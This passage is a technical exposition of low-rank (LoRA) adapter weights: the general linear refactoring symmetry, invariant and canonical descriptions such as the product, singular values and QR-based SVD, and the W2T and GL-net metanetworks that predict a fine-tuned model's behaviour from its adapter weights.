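# Learning from low-rank adapter weights: the general linear symmetry and the prediction of what a fine-tuned model does

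## What is a low-rank adapter, and why can the same one be written in many ways?

Fine-tuning takes a pretrained model and trains it further on a smaller body of data, so that it writes in a certain style, draws a certain person or does better at a certain task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning a large neural network that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, called the adapter, to be used alongside them. People save and share adapters as separate files, and in recent years researchers have started to treat these files as data. They train a second network that takes an adapter's weights as input and predicts something about the fine-tuned model, such as its accuracy on a test or the kind of data it was fine-tuned on, without running the model.

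Infinitely many sets of stored numbers describe exactly the same adapter, and a network that takes the numbers as input without accounting for this can give a different answer for each set.

### How LoRA changes a model

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, each copy took 350 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) based *LoRA* on the hypothesis that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A matrix of rank 1 is a single column times a single row, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products and no fewer.

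Take one weight matrix W of the pretrained model (the base model), with m rows and n columns. LoRA replaces it by

W + (α/r)·BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant fixed in advance. B and A are the factors, r is the rank of the adapter, and the term added to W is the update, ΔW. Training changes only B and A. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the model begins exactly where the base model stands. Afterwards the user can add the update into W, which makes the fine-tuned model as fast as the original, or keep the factors separate and swap them for another pair when the task changes. The scale α/r is the same number however one writes the factors, so the algebra below absorbs it into B and drops it.

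The saving is large because r is small. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) mentions m = n = 4096 and r = 8 as a sufficient setting for a language model with 7 billion parameters. W then holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while the two factors hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task on GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB, with r = 4 and only two of the matrices in each attention layer adapted. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 GB, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 TB. Quality was on a par with full fine-tuning or better across the models they tested.

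### Adapters as a kind of data

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), describes LoRA as now the standard way to fine-tune large models. The adapter is often only 1 or 2% of the size of the whole model, which makes it easy to share. People publish adapters on model hubs, exchange them with others who have the same base model, and load them on demand, as *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes.

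Hugging Face, the largest hub for language models, hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) collected those for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most public adapters at the time. It dropped files without a licence, files with unusual features, and a few broken files, whose shapes did not fit the stated base model or whose values were absurdly large or not numbers. The remaining 958 adapters vary in rank and in which layers they adapt.

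Documentation of shared models is patchy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of all models on Hugging Face have a model card, the page on which an uploader describes the model, and that the median card is about 240 words long. Documentation appears to be worse for image generation. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to find adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, surveyed 63,288 image-generation adapters on one platform and found rich training metadata for fewer than a quarter.

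It is easy to get wrong which base model an adapter belongs to. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two families of base model, and found that six worked on the base model specified for their family. Of the files that loaded, two thirds targeted a different base model, and a further 18% had weights so close to zero that they did almost nothing. The low success rate suggests more adapters are broken than really are, since a file made for version 0.2 of a model works for people who use that version. But it seems a fair measure of how far one can trust a casual reading of the label, and it is a good reason to want information from the weights themselves.

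### The symmetry

Let G be any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns. Multiplying G by its inverse gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so one can slip the pair in between the factors:

BA = B(GG⁻¹)A = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

A refactoring replaces the factors (B, A) with (BG, G⁻¹A), where G is any invertible r by r matrix. The new factors have the same shapes and the same product as the old ones. The fine-tuned model uses the factors only through their product, so its output is the same for every input. The invertible r by r matrices form the general linear group, written GL(r).

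A case small enough to check by hand has m = 3, n = 2 and r = 2:

```
    ( 1  0 )         ( 3  0 )          ( 3  0 )
B = ( 0  2 )     A = ( 0  1 )     BA = ( 0  2 )
    ( 0  0 )                           ( 0  0 )

    ( 1  1 )         ( 1 -1 )
G = ( 0  1 )   G⁻¹ = ( 0  1 )

     ( 1  1 )          ( 3 -1 )                  ( 3  0 )
BG = ( 0  2 )    G⁻¹A = ( 0  1 )    (BG)(G⁻¹A) = ( 0  2 )
     ( 0  0 )                                    ( 0  0 )
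```

In the top right corner of the last product, the new 1 in BG and the new −1 in G⁻¹A cancel.

Some refactorings are easy to picture. Call column i of B together with row i of A the i-th rank coordinate. Multiplying the column by 10 and dividing the row by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged, and corresponds to a diagonal G. Reordering the rank coordinates corresponds to a permutation matrix. A rotation corresponds to an orthogonal matrix Q, whose inverse is its transpose, so the factors become BQ and QᵀA. The G in the example is a fourth kind, a shear, which mixes a multiple of one coordinate into the other. GL(r) contains every such shear.

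An adapter usually covers many weight matrices, and G can be chosen freely for each one. With L adapted matrices there are L separate copies of GL(r), and Putterman and colleagues explain that a model that takes adapters as input has to handle all of them at once.

G has r² entries, so r² of the r(m + n) numbers stored for each matrix carry no information about the update. This leaves r(m + n − r), which is the dimension of the set of matrices of rank r. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to describe what LoRA can reach. In the small example, 4 of the 10 stored numbers are redundant, and the remaining 6 are enough to fill a 3 by 2 matrix. With m = n = 4096 and r = 8, only 64 of 65,536 numbers are redundant, about a tenth of a percent. Even this small redundancy matters, because the factors can move any distance along those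 64 directions without changing the update. For example, multiplying B by a million and dividing A by a million changes every nonzero number in the file by a factor of a million but leaves the model the same.

When B and A have full rank, meaning that the r columns of B are independent and so are the r rows of A, refactoring is the only way to get different factors with the same product. Kim (2026) gives the short proof in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. If two pairs have the same product, the columns of both B matrices span the same r-dimensional space, so one B is the other times a unique invertible G. Cancelling B then shows that the A matrices differ by G⁻¹. The full-rank condition fails at the start of training, when B is zero and every A gives the same zero update.

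Most earlier work on networks that read the weights of other networks focuses on a different symmetry, which does not carry over to adapters. In an ordinary network, reordering the neurons of a hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged, provided their incoming and outgoing weights are reordered to match. Two networks trained from scratch therefore have no common numbering of neurons. Adapters for the same base model do, because they all attach to the same frozen W. Swapping the first two rows of ΔW in the example would give the base model's first output neuron the change meant for its second. Correcting this would require reordering W too, and the adapter would then no longer fit the shared base model. Row 17 of an update therefore refers to the same neuron in every adapter for that matrix, which makes adapters easier to read in this respect than the weights of networks in general.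 Putterman and colleagues connect this to model merging, where neuron permutations do serious harm when people average networks trained from scratch, but simple averaging often works for fine-tuned models.

### Orbits, invariance and equivariance

The orbit of a factor pair is the set of all pairs that refactoring can produce from it. The pairs (B, A) and (BG, G⁻¹A) above are in the same orbit, along with infinitely many others.

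A function of the factors is invariant if it has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The sum of the entries of BA is invariant, and equals 5 for both versions of the example, but the sum of the entries of B is not, because refactoring changes it from 3 to 4. The fine-tuned model's behavior, such as its accuracy or its tendency to produce harmful text, depends only on ΔW and the base model, so a correct predictor of that behavior must be invariant.

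A function whose output is also a pair of factors is equivariant if refactoring its input by G refactors its output by the same G. Doubling B is equivariant, because it turns (BG, G⁻¹A) into (2BG, G⁻¹A), which is (2B, A) refactored by G. Replacing every negative entry with zero, a standard operation in neural networks, is not equivariant. It leaves the example's original A unchanged but turns the first row of G⁻¹A from (3, −1) into (3, 0), so the second result is no longer G⁻¹ times the first.

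A metanetwork is a network that takes another network's weights as input. The simplest metanetwork for adapters puts the entries of B and A in one list and feeds it to an ordinary network. This design has no built-in invariance, so the network would have to learn from examples that very different lists can represent the same adapter. GL-net, which Putterman and colleagues propose, builds in invariance with equivariant layers and an invariant output stage.

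One more tool recurs throughout the subject: the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a unit vector in the input space, each u is a unit vector in the output space, and the update maps each v to its matching u multiplied by the singular value σ. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. In the example, the singular values are 3 and 2, so the update maps the first v to 3 times the first u and the second v to 2 times the second u. The singular values depend only on ΔW, so they are the same for every pair on an orbit. The SVD is also a natural way to get a canonical form, which is one agreed representative for each orbit.

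Nobody refactors adapters before uploading them, but training has the same effect because it starts from a random A. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting factors rotates the final factors in the same way and leaves the update unchanged, so the saved basis comes from the random start. Adam, the optimiser that Hu and colleagues used, sets a separate step size for each stored number, which does not commute with rotation. In Singh's experiments, two LoRA adapters that begin as the same function in rotated bases start to differ at the first step. *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) reports that scale has a similar effect. When the sizes of the two factors differ between runs, training often diverges even if the combined weights start out identical.

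The factors might still hold a little information that their product does not. Under Adam, the starting basis influences where training ends, so a saved pair might contain traces of how it was trained. Putterman and colleagues say that "almost all" tasks of interest are invariant. The "almost" is apt because, although a question about what the model does must have an invariant answer, a question about the training run, such as which optimiser produced the file, need not have one.

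### What goes wrong when factors are averaged

Having many ways to write the same adapter causes problems, which are easiest to see when merging adapters. Suppose two people upload (B, A) and (−B, −A). The minus signs cancel in the product, so these are the same adapter, and any sensible average should return it. But averaging the factors entry by entry gives zero matrices for both B and A, so the merged adapter does nothing.

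The general formula shows where the error enters. Mix two adapters with weights λ and 1 − λ, factors first, and the product is

λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out in explaining why it merges the full updates. The last term pairs one adapter's B with the other's A, two matrices that were never trained together. *GPart* (2026) derives the same cross terms and concludes that merging factors is in general a different operation from merging updates. Subtracting the formula from the correct average λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂ leaves a gap of λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂). The gap vanishes if the two adapters share one factor exactly, and sometimes by luck. The worked example is a lucky case: averaging (B, A) with its sheared version (BG, G⁻¹A) happens to return the right update. Averaging it with a copy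 that lists the two rank coordinates in the opposite order does not. The result is

```
( 1.5  0.5 )                  ( 3  0 )
( 3    1   )     instead of   ( 0  2 )
( 0    0   )                  ( 0  0 )
```

which has rank 1 and sends the first input direction mostly to the wrong output.

*TwistedMerge* (2026) ran the test on five groups of eight trained rank-4 adapters attached to a frozen image classifier. It rewrote the adapters in equivalent ways and merged them again. Plain factor averaging gave a different merged update each time. Merging through the SVD of the full updates was stable, as was a method that first aligns the adapters' bases. The relative change in the merged update was about 3.2 higher under plain averaging than under alignment (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 3.4). The experiment confirms the algebra on trained weights, but the adapters covered only a single layer and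 a classification head, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a large language model would lose.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which personalises models by mixing several adapters, still averages factors by default. This is practical because the average of two rank-r factor pairs is another rank-r pair and fits in a file of the same size, whereas the average of two updates can have rank 2r. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tries to keep that advantage while reducing the cancellation by taking the SVD of each update and rotating the singular directions towards a common reference before averaging.

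### What goes wrong when rank coordinates are read one at a time

Some methods score each rank coordinate for importance and delete the low-scoring ones to shrink the adapter. These scores depend on G, so the same adapter can get different scores when it is written in a different way.

In the original version of the example, the second rank coordinate contributes a single entry, the 2 in the middle of ΔW. If we measure size by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), deleting that coordinate changes the update by 2. Refactoring with a shear whose rows are (1, t) and (0, 1) turns the second coordinate into the column (t, 2, 0) times the row (0, 1), which has size √(t² + 4). This is about 2.24 at t = 1, the G used above, and just over 100 at t = 100. The first coordinate grows too, but the added parts cancel, so the update stays the same. Kim proves that for any full-rank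 adapter with r at least 2, the size of a given rank coordinate can take any value from the smallest nonzero singular value of the product upwards, while the product stays fixed. In this example the smallest singular value is 2, which is the second coordinate's size at t = 0.

Scores based on gradients, which measure how fast the training loss responds to each stored number, have the same problem. Multiplying B by c and dividing A by c multiplies the gradient for A by c and divides the gradient for B by c. Kim tested this on six trained adapters, of which three had rank 16 and judged the sentiment of film reviews, and three had rank 8 and recognised paraphrases. Rescaling the rank coordinates changed none of the models' predictions, but it changed which coordinates had the highest gradient scores. The top 12 before rescaling and the top 12 after had a median overlap of 42% in the sentiment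 adapters (out of 384 coordinates) and 33% in the paraphrase adapters (out of 288).

Deleting the lowest-scoring quarter also removed partly different coordinates in the two versions. At the median, about 57% of the deleted coordinates were the same in the sentiment adapters and about 63% in the paraphrase adapters. The two pruned models were still almost equally accurate, with a median gap of 0.34 percentage points on sentiment and zero on paraphrases, so a user who wanted only a smaller file might not care which version the scores came from. The difference matters more to someone who wants to explain what a particular rank coordinate does. Balancing the sizes of each column of B and its matching row of A before scoring brought the overlap back to 100% in all six adapters, but balancing removes only the freedom to rescale. If a refactoring mixes coordinates, as the shear does, a mixed coordinate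 in one version has no single counterpart in the other.

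## Which descriptions of an adapter do not depend on how it was factored?

The most obvious invariant description of an adapter is the update ΔW, but it is very large. Most other descriptions in use are meant to keep its content, or the useful part of it, in less space.

### The product

A useful description must be invariant and must also differ between adapters that differ by more than their factoring. Assigning the same number to every adapter meets only the first requirement. ΔW meets the second because, as Kim proves, full-rank factor pairs with the same product always lie in the same orbit. Putterman and colleagues give an explicit formula for the G that connects two such pairs.

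Suppose BA = B′A′ and all four factors have full rank. Then AAᵀ is invertible, and one can define the r by r matrix

H = A′Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying both sides of BA = B′A′ on the right by Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ gives B = B′H, where H = A′Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Since B has rank r, H is invertible. Cancelling B′ from B′HA = B′A′ then gives HA = A′.

If G = H⁻¹, then B′ = BG and A′ = G⁻¹A, so (B′, A′) is a refactoring of (B, A). In the running example, the formula gives an H with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), which is the inverse of the shear that turned the first pair into the second.

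Any invariant function of full-rank factors is therefore a function of ΔW alone. One can evaluate it from ΔW by choosing any pair of factors with that product, because every such pair gives the same value. Putterman and colleagues combine this with a general theorem about invariant functions to show that, on any closed and bounded set of full-rank pairs, an ordinary network that takes the entries of ΔW as input can approximate every continuous invariant function to any desired accuracy. This guarantees that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them from a few thousand example adapters. An ordinary network on the raw factors has the same guarantee, but it still has to learn the symmetry from data.

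### When the rank falls short

The proof fails if either factor has rank less than r. For example, B is zero at the start of training, and the pair (0, A) has the same product as (0, 0). If A is nonzero, these two pairs lie in different orbits, because refactoring turns (0, A) into (0, G⁻¹A), and G⁻¹A is also nonzero.

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, show that the pairs (B, A) that produce an update fall into more than one orbit whenever the update's rank ρ is below both r and n. If the update is written with only ρ rank coordinates and the remaining columns of B are zero, the remaining rows of A can hold anything, because they are multiplied by zeros. The rank of A depends on those rows, and refactoring cannot change it, so pairs in which A has different ranks lie in different orbits.

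The rank of A is therefore invariant, and it cannot always be determined from ΔW. But it is discontinuous, since A can have rank 1 while matrices arbitrarily close to it have rank 2. Li and colleagues prove that a continuous invariant function depends only on the product, even where the rank is less than full. For example, when B = 0, refactoring (0, A) with G = tI gives (0, A/t), which approaches (0, 0) as t grows. An invariant function has the same value at all these pairs, so if it is continuous, it also has that value at (0, 0). Its value at (0, A) is therefore the same for every A. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the general version, in which refactorings of any pair come arbitrarily close to pairs whose factors have no more rank than the product. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so an invariant one can take ΔW as its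 input without losing any information it could use.

### What it costs to form ΔW

Multiplying out the factors takes mnr multiplications, about 134 million when m = n = 4096 and r = 8, and the product ΔW takes more memory than the factors. The predictor must also be larger, because each unit in its first layer needs one weight for each of the mn entries of ΔW, and an adapter may cover a hundred matrices or more.

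Putterman and colleagues timed their designs on rank-4 adapters sized for the GPT-3 family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with one adapted attention matrix per layer. The network that took the multiplied-out updates as input ran out of memory on adapters for the largest models. Their other designs needed less than a second of preprocessing per adapter at every size.

Comparing two adapters is much cheaper than describing one. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which looks for traces of harmful fine-tuning, measures how similar two updates are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results over all adapted matrices. This is the Frobenius inner product. For a single matrix it equals

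⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)

where both brackets are r by r matrices. At the sizes above, this takes about half a million multiplications and never forms either update. The running example has an inner product of 3² + 2² = 13 with itself and −13 with its own negative. A table of such similarities is invariant and is enough for methods that work by comparing examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification.

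### Singular values and subspaces

The singular values of ΔW are also invariant and take up far less space, with r numbers per adapted matrix. One of the simpler designs that Putterman and colleagues test feeds these values to an ordinary network, following earlier work that used them to estimate the size of an adapter's training set.

But different updates can have the same singular values. In the running example, ΔW and −ΔW both have singular values 3 and 2. Given the input (1, 0), the first adds (3, 0, 0) to the layer's output and the second subtracts it. Negating one factor turns ΔW into −ΔW, and Putterman and colleagues point out that this can destroy the fine-tuned model's performance.

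Singular values lose much more than the sign of an update. Li and colleagues list the transformations that leave them unchanged, which replace an update W with PWR, where P and R are orthogonal matrices acting on the output and input spaces. Two updates of the same shape have the same singular values exactly when such a pair turns one into the other. Rotating the output space of a trained network would therefore preserve the singular values but send the adapter's changes to different combinations of neurons. Singular values give how strongly an adapter acts along each of its r directions, but not what those directions are.

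One can also keep the directions and drop the strengths. Cesista and colleagues, whose interest is in training adapters, use the matrix

P_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

which projects any output vector onto the space that the columns of B span. Replacing B with BG gives BG(GᵀBᵀBG)⁻¹GᵀBᵀ, and every G cancels. A similar projector exists for the rows of A. In the running example, P_B keeps the first two output coordinates and removes the third, while the projector for A is the identity. Both would be the same if the update had 300 and 0.2 in place of 3 and 2.

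The singular values and the projectors together still do not determine ΔW, because they leave out which output direction goes with which input direction, and with what sign. For example, ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values and the same projectors.

### A canonical form from QR and SVD

The full SVD includes the pairing, since each term σuvᵀ pairs one output direction with one input direction. A standard SVD routine requires forming ΔW first. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *W2T* by working from the factors.

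1. Split B into Q_B R_B, where the r columns of Q_B are unit vectors at right angles to one another and R_B is an upper triangular r by r matrix. This is called a thin QR decomposition.
2. Split Aᵀ into Q_A R_A in the same way.
3. Multiply the two small matrices to get the core, M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is r by r.
4. Take the SVD of the core, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ, and set U = Q_BÛ and V = Q_AV̂.

Substituting the first two steps into the product gives

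ΔW = BA = Q_B R_B R_Aᵀ Q_Aᵀ = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The columns of Q_B and Q_A are orthonormal, so multiplying by these matrices preserves lengths and angles. The columns of U and V are therefore orthonormal too, and UΣVᵀ is an exact SVD of ΔW.

Here are the steps for the sheared version of the running example, with B = (1 1; 0 2; 0 0) and A = (3 −1; 0 1), rounded to two decimals:

```
      ( 1  0 )           ( 1  1 )
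Q_B = ( 0  1 )     R_B = ( 0  2 )
      ( 0  0 )

      (  0.95  0.32 )          ( 3.16  -0.32 )
Q_A = ( -0.32  0.95 )    R_A = ( 0      0.95 )

      (  2.85  0.95 )
M   = ( -0.63  1.90 )
```

The original factors give a different core, which is diagonal with entries 3 and 2. Both cores have singular values 3 and 2, and after step 4 both give the same map, which sends the first input direction to the first output direction with strength 3 and the second input direction to the second output direction with strength 2.

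The canonical form also solves the pruning problem from the last section. The effect of deleting a raw rank coordinate depends on the choice of factors, but deleting the k-th singular component always changes the update by σₖ in norm.

This method takes on the order of (m + n)r² + r³ operations. With m = n = 4096 and r = 8, that is about 525,000, roughly 256 times fewer than multiplying out the factors. Han and colleagues measured a median of 0.779 milliseconds per update, against 73.17 milliseconds for a direct SVD of ΔW. In 32-bit arithmetic, the singular values from the two methods differed by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error.

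If a method needs factors rather than a list of pieces, it can split each singular value σ evenly between B and A, so that B has columns √σ·u and A has rows √σ·vᵀ. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* uses this pair as its representative of an update.

### Signs and ties

The SVD is not quite unique. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, one can flip the signs of u and v together without changing the update. This can be done independently for each piece, so a rank-8 update has 2⁸ = 256 equally valid versions of its SVD. Flipping only u or only v negates that piece, which changes the update.

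Equal singular values leave more freedom in choosing the input and output directions. If both singular values in the running example were 3, any two input directions at right angles would work, as long as the output directions turned with them.

W2T deals with both by convention. It always uses the same SVD routine, sorts the singular values from largest to smallest and normalises the signs. One possible sign rule is to flip each pair, if necessary, so that the entry of u with the largest absolute value is positive. Any such rule is discontinuous somewhere. Under this one, (0.71, −0.70) stays the same but (0.70, −0.71) becomes (−0.70, 0.71), so two nearly identical vectors end up pointing in almost opposite directions.

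Ties cause a similar jump, and they do not have to be exact. Take a small number ε and compare two updates:

```
( 3+ε   0  )          ( 3  ε )
(  0   3-ε )          ( ε  3 )
(  0    0  )          ( 0  0 )
```

Both have singular values 3 + ε and 3 − ε, and their corresponding entries differ by at most ε. Yet however small ε is, the first has input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second has input directions at 45 degrees to these. Two adapters that do nearly the same thing can therefore have canonical directions that look unrelated.

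Han and colleagues tested the convention by refactoring trained adapters with random matrices G, 30 times at each of several strengths. With the canonical form, the vector their network produced for an adapter barely changed and its predictions mostly stayed the same, whereas with raw factors both changed sharply. This is good evidence that the convention works when the same adapter is factored in different ways. The experiment does not test near-ties between different adapters, where a predictor would have to learn from examples that two different-looking lists of pieces are nearly equivalent.

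Another option is to use quantities in which the sign cancels, such as the matrix uuᵀ, which is the same for u and −u. But using uuᵀ and vvᵀ separately discards the relative sign of u and v, so ΔW and −ΔW become indistinguishable again. The product uvᵀ keeps the relative sign but requires mn entries per piece.

For some purposes this loss is acceptable. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* keeps only the leading output direction u₁ of each adapted matrix, aligns these vectors and joins them into one list. This choice is based on an idealised rank-one adapter, in which a cue in the input activates the update and the output direction carries the subject the adapter has learned to draw. Changing the trigger word would change the input direction, and changing the adapter's strength would change σ. Neither would affect u₁ in this model, which makes u₁ suitable for screening adapters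 that people may have disguised.

### Aligning factors to a template

Putterman and colleagues also try a canonical form that needs no SVD of the update. They call it O-Align, after O(r), the group of orthogonal r by r matrices. For each adapted matrix it takes a template pair (B₀, A₀) at random from the training set, and then rotates every other adapter's factors to lie as close to the template as possible. It looks for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

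‖BQ − B₀‖² + ‖QᵀA − A₀‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Rotation does not change the size of B or A, so when one expands the squares only the cross terms depend on Q. Minimising the distance then means maximising the trace of QᵀS, where S = BᵀB₀ + AA₀ᵀ is an r by r matrix. If the SVD of S is PDRᵀ, the best rotation is Q = PRᵀ.

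Rotating the factors first, to BT and TᵀA for an orthogonal T, does not change the aligned B. S becomes TᵀS and the best rotation becomes TᵀQ, so the aligned B is BT·TᵀQ = BQ. Sign flips and reorderings of the rank coordinates are also orthogonal, so alignment removes them without any special rule. As long as S is invertible, the solution is unique and varies smoothly, even when singular values of ΔW are nearly equal.

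Rotations cannot undo a rescaling, because they preserve the norm of each factor. Taking G = 10·I multiplies B by 10 and divides A by 10. In the running example, the norm of B goes from √5 ≈ 2.2 to about 22, and the norm of A from about 3.2 to 0.32. The choice of Q changes as well, since S becomes 10BᵀB₀ + 0.1AA₀ᵀ, which increases the weight of the B term relative to the A term a hundredfold. A network on factors aligned in this way can still give different outputs for the same adapter, and Putterman and colleagues class the design as invariant to O(r) but not to GL(r).

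Balancing the factors before aligning them would close the gap. A pair is balanced when BᵀB = AAᵀ, as in the version with √σ on each side. Li and colleagues explain that the balanced pairs in a full-rank orbit are those with the smallest total squared norm, and that they differ from one another only by a rotation. Alignment removes that rotation. In the running example, the original factors have a total squared norm of 5 + 10 = 15, while the balanced ones have 2 × (3 + 2) = 10.

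Training does not balance the factors by itself. Li and colleagues restate a known conservation law that BᵀB − AAᵀ never changes if gradient descent takes very small steps with the same learning rate for both factors. Since B starts at zero, the difference stays at minus the starting value of AAᵀ instead of reaching zero. The law suggests that adapters trained with one recipe have roughly comparable scales, in which case O-Align's shortcoming would do limited harm. But the law does not cover Adam, and adapters on a public hub come from many recipes.

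### How W2T turns the pieces into tokens

Once an adapter is in canonical form, a general-purpose network can take it as input. W2T (Weight-to-Token) uses Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A Transformer takes a collection of vectors called tokens and updates each one using information from the others. W2T makes one token for every singular piece of every adapted matrix.

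The output direction u and the input direction v belong to different spaces and often have different lengths, so each goes through its own learned projection. The network joins the two results and mixes them with another learned matrix into a single vector z. The singular value comes in separately. W2T takes log(1 + σ), which keeps very large values from dominating, and a small network turns this number into two vectors, γ and β. The token is

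τ = z ⊙ (1 + tanh γ) + β

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the singular value can scale each entry of z by anything from 0 to 2 and then shift it. In this way the strength of a piece controls how much of its direction reaches the token.

W2T first runs a Transformer on the r tokens of one adapted matrix at a time, treating them as a set. It then sums the resulting tokens into one vector for the matrix, weighted by the normalised singular values. In the running example, the two pieces get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 if the weights add up to 1. W2T adds two learned labels to each matrix's vector, one for the depth of the layer and one for the type of matrix, such as the query or value matrix in an attention layer. A second Transformer combines information from the vectors of all the adapted matrices in the model, and a final weighted sum gives one vector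 for the adapter, which a classifier or regressor uses to make its prediction.

These layers do not enforce invariance, so all of it comes from the canonical form. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged but generally changes its token. A network could remove this dependence by processing both (u, v) and (−u, −v) and adding the results, which would take about twice the computation. If an update has rank below r, its last pieces have σ = 0, so their u and v are arbitrary. These pieces get zero weight in the sum, but they have already influenced the other tokens through the first Transformer.

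For adapters trained on celebrity photographs, Han and colleagues' network uses tokens of 128 numbers, with one layer in the first Transformer and two in the second. It has 17.75 million parameters, compared with 23.16 million for their version of GL-net and 51.06 million for an ordinary network that takes the flattened factors as input.

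## How can a network respect the symmetry in its own layers?

Han and colleagues remove the choice of factors from the data before training, so they can use ordinary Transformer layers afterwards. GL-net, by Putterman and colleagues, takes the factors as stored and uses only layers that respect refactoring. It follows a standard recipe for invariant networks, with a few equivariant layers followed by an invariant output stage. Each equivariant layer passes G on to its output unchanged, and the output stage cancels it.

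Multiplying out BA immediately would also give invariance, but with the drawback described in the last section. The equivariant layers shrink the factors first, so their product is small too.

### Linear layers

For an adapted matrix with m rows and n columns, a linear layer of GL-net has two learned matrices. Φ has m columns, Ψ has n columns, and each can have any number of rows. The layer sends B to ΦB and A to AΨᵀ. Refactoring mixes the columns of B, while Φ mixes its rows, so the order of the two operations makes no difference:

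Φ(BG) = (ΦB)G  and  (G⁻¹A)Ψᵀ = G⁻¹(AΨᵀ)

In the running example, take Φ = (1 1 1) and Ψ = (1 1), which add up the rows of B and the columns of A. The original factors give the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 1). The sheared factors give the row (1, 3) and the column (2, 1), which are the original results refactored by the same G. In both cases, the row times the column is 5, the sum of all the entries of BA.

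Φ has a column for every output neuron of the base model's matrix, so the layer only works with matrices of one shape. But the sizes of Φ and Ψ don't depend on the rank r, so the same layer can process adapters of rank 4 and rank 64.

A linear layer usually adds a learned constant to its output. Here the constant must be zero, because equivariance would require any other value to change with G.

The layer also has far fewer weights than an unrestricted linear map between the same inputs and outputs. With m = n = 4096, r = 8 and 32 rows in each of Φ and Ψ, the layer has 262,144 weights, while the unrestricted map would have about 33.5 million, 128 times as many.

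### Why there are no other linear layers

Putterman and colleagues prove that every equivariant linear layer has this form. Their proof uses Schur's lemma, a basic result about linear maps that commute with a group of transformations.

B splits into m rows and A into n columns, and each of these pieces is a list of r numbers. Refactoring turns a row b of B into bG and a column a of A into G⁻¹a, without mixing the pieces. An invertible matrix can turn any nonzero list of r numbers into any other, so no smaller nonzero subspace stays in place under every G. The pieces therefore cannot be split further, and Schur's lemma applies. If an input piece and an output piece transform in the same way, the only equivariant linear maps between them are the multiples of one fixed map. If they transform differently, the only equivariant linear map is zero.

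All rows of B transform in the same way, so the layer can make each output row any linear combination of the input rows, with the entries of Φ as coefficients. It can combine the columns of A in the same way, with the entries of Ψ as coefficients.

An equivariant linear layer cannot use B to compute the new A. Refactoring with G = 2I doubles B and halves A. A linear map from B to the new A would then double its output, but equivariance requires the output to halve, so the map must be zero.

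One weight matrix also cannot contribute to another. Each adapted matrix has its own G, so the second matrix can be refactored without changing the first. Any contribution from the first to the second would then have to change even though its input stayed the same.

The rule against mixing B and A exists because GL(r) includes non-orthogonal matrices. If refactorings were limited to orthogonal matrices Q, a row b of B would become bQ and a column a of A would become Qᵀa. Written as a row, that column becomes aᵀQ, so it transforms the same way as b. A layer could then send B to ΦB + ΘAᵀ, where Θ is a further learned matrix. Balanced factors can be refactored only by orthogonal matrices, so a network that balanced its input first could use this larger family of layers.

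With these linear layers, GL-net processes the adapted matrices from different layers of the fine-tuned model separately until the output stage, whereas W2T combines them with a second Transformer. Only linear equivariant maps have to keep the matrices separate. A nonlinear equivariant step could share information between them, for example by multiplying one matrix's B by a number computed from another matrix's update, but GL-net has no such step.

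### A nonlinearity that survives refactoring

Two linear layers in a row send B to Φ₂Φ₁B, which a single layer could do with Φ = Φ₂Φ₁, so extra depth adds nothing unless something nonlinear comes between the layers. Most networks apply a function s to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first section showed that the ReLU is not equivariant, and no other nonlinear function applied this way can be either.

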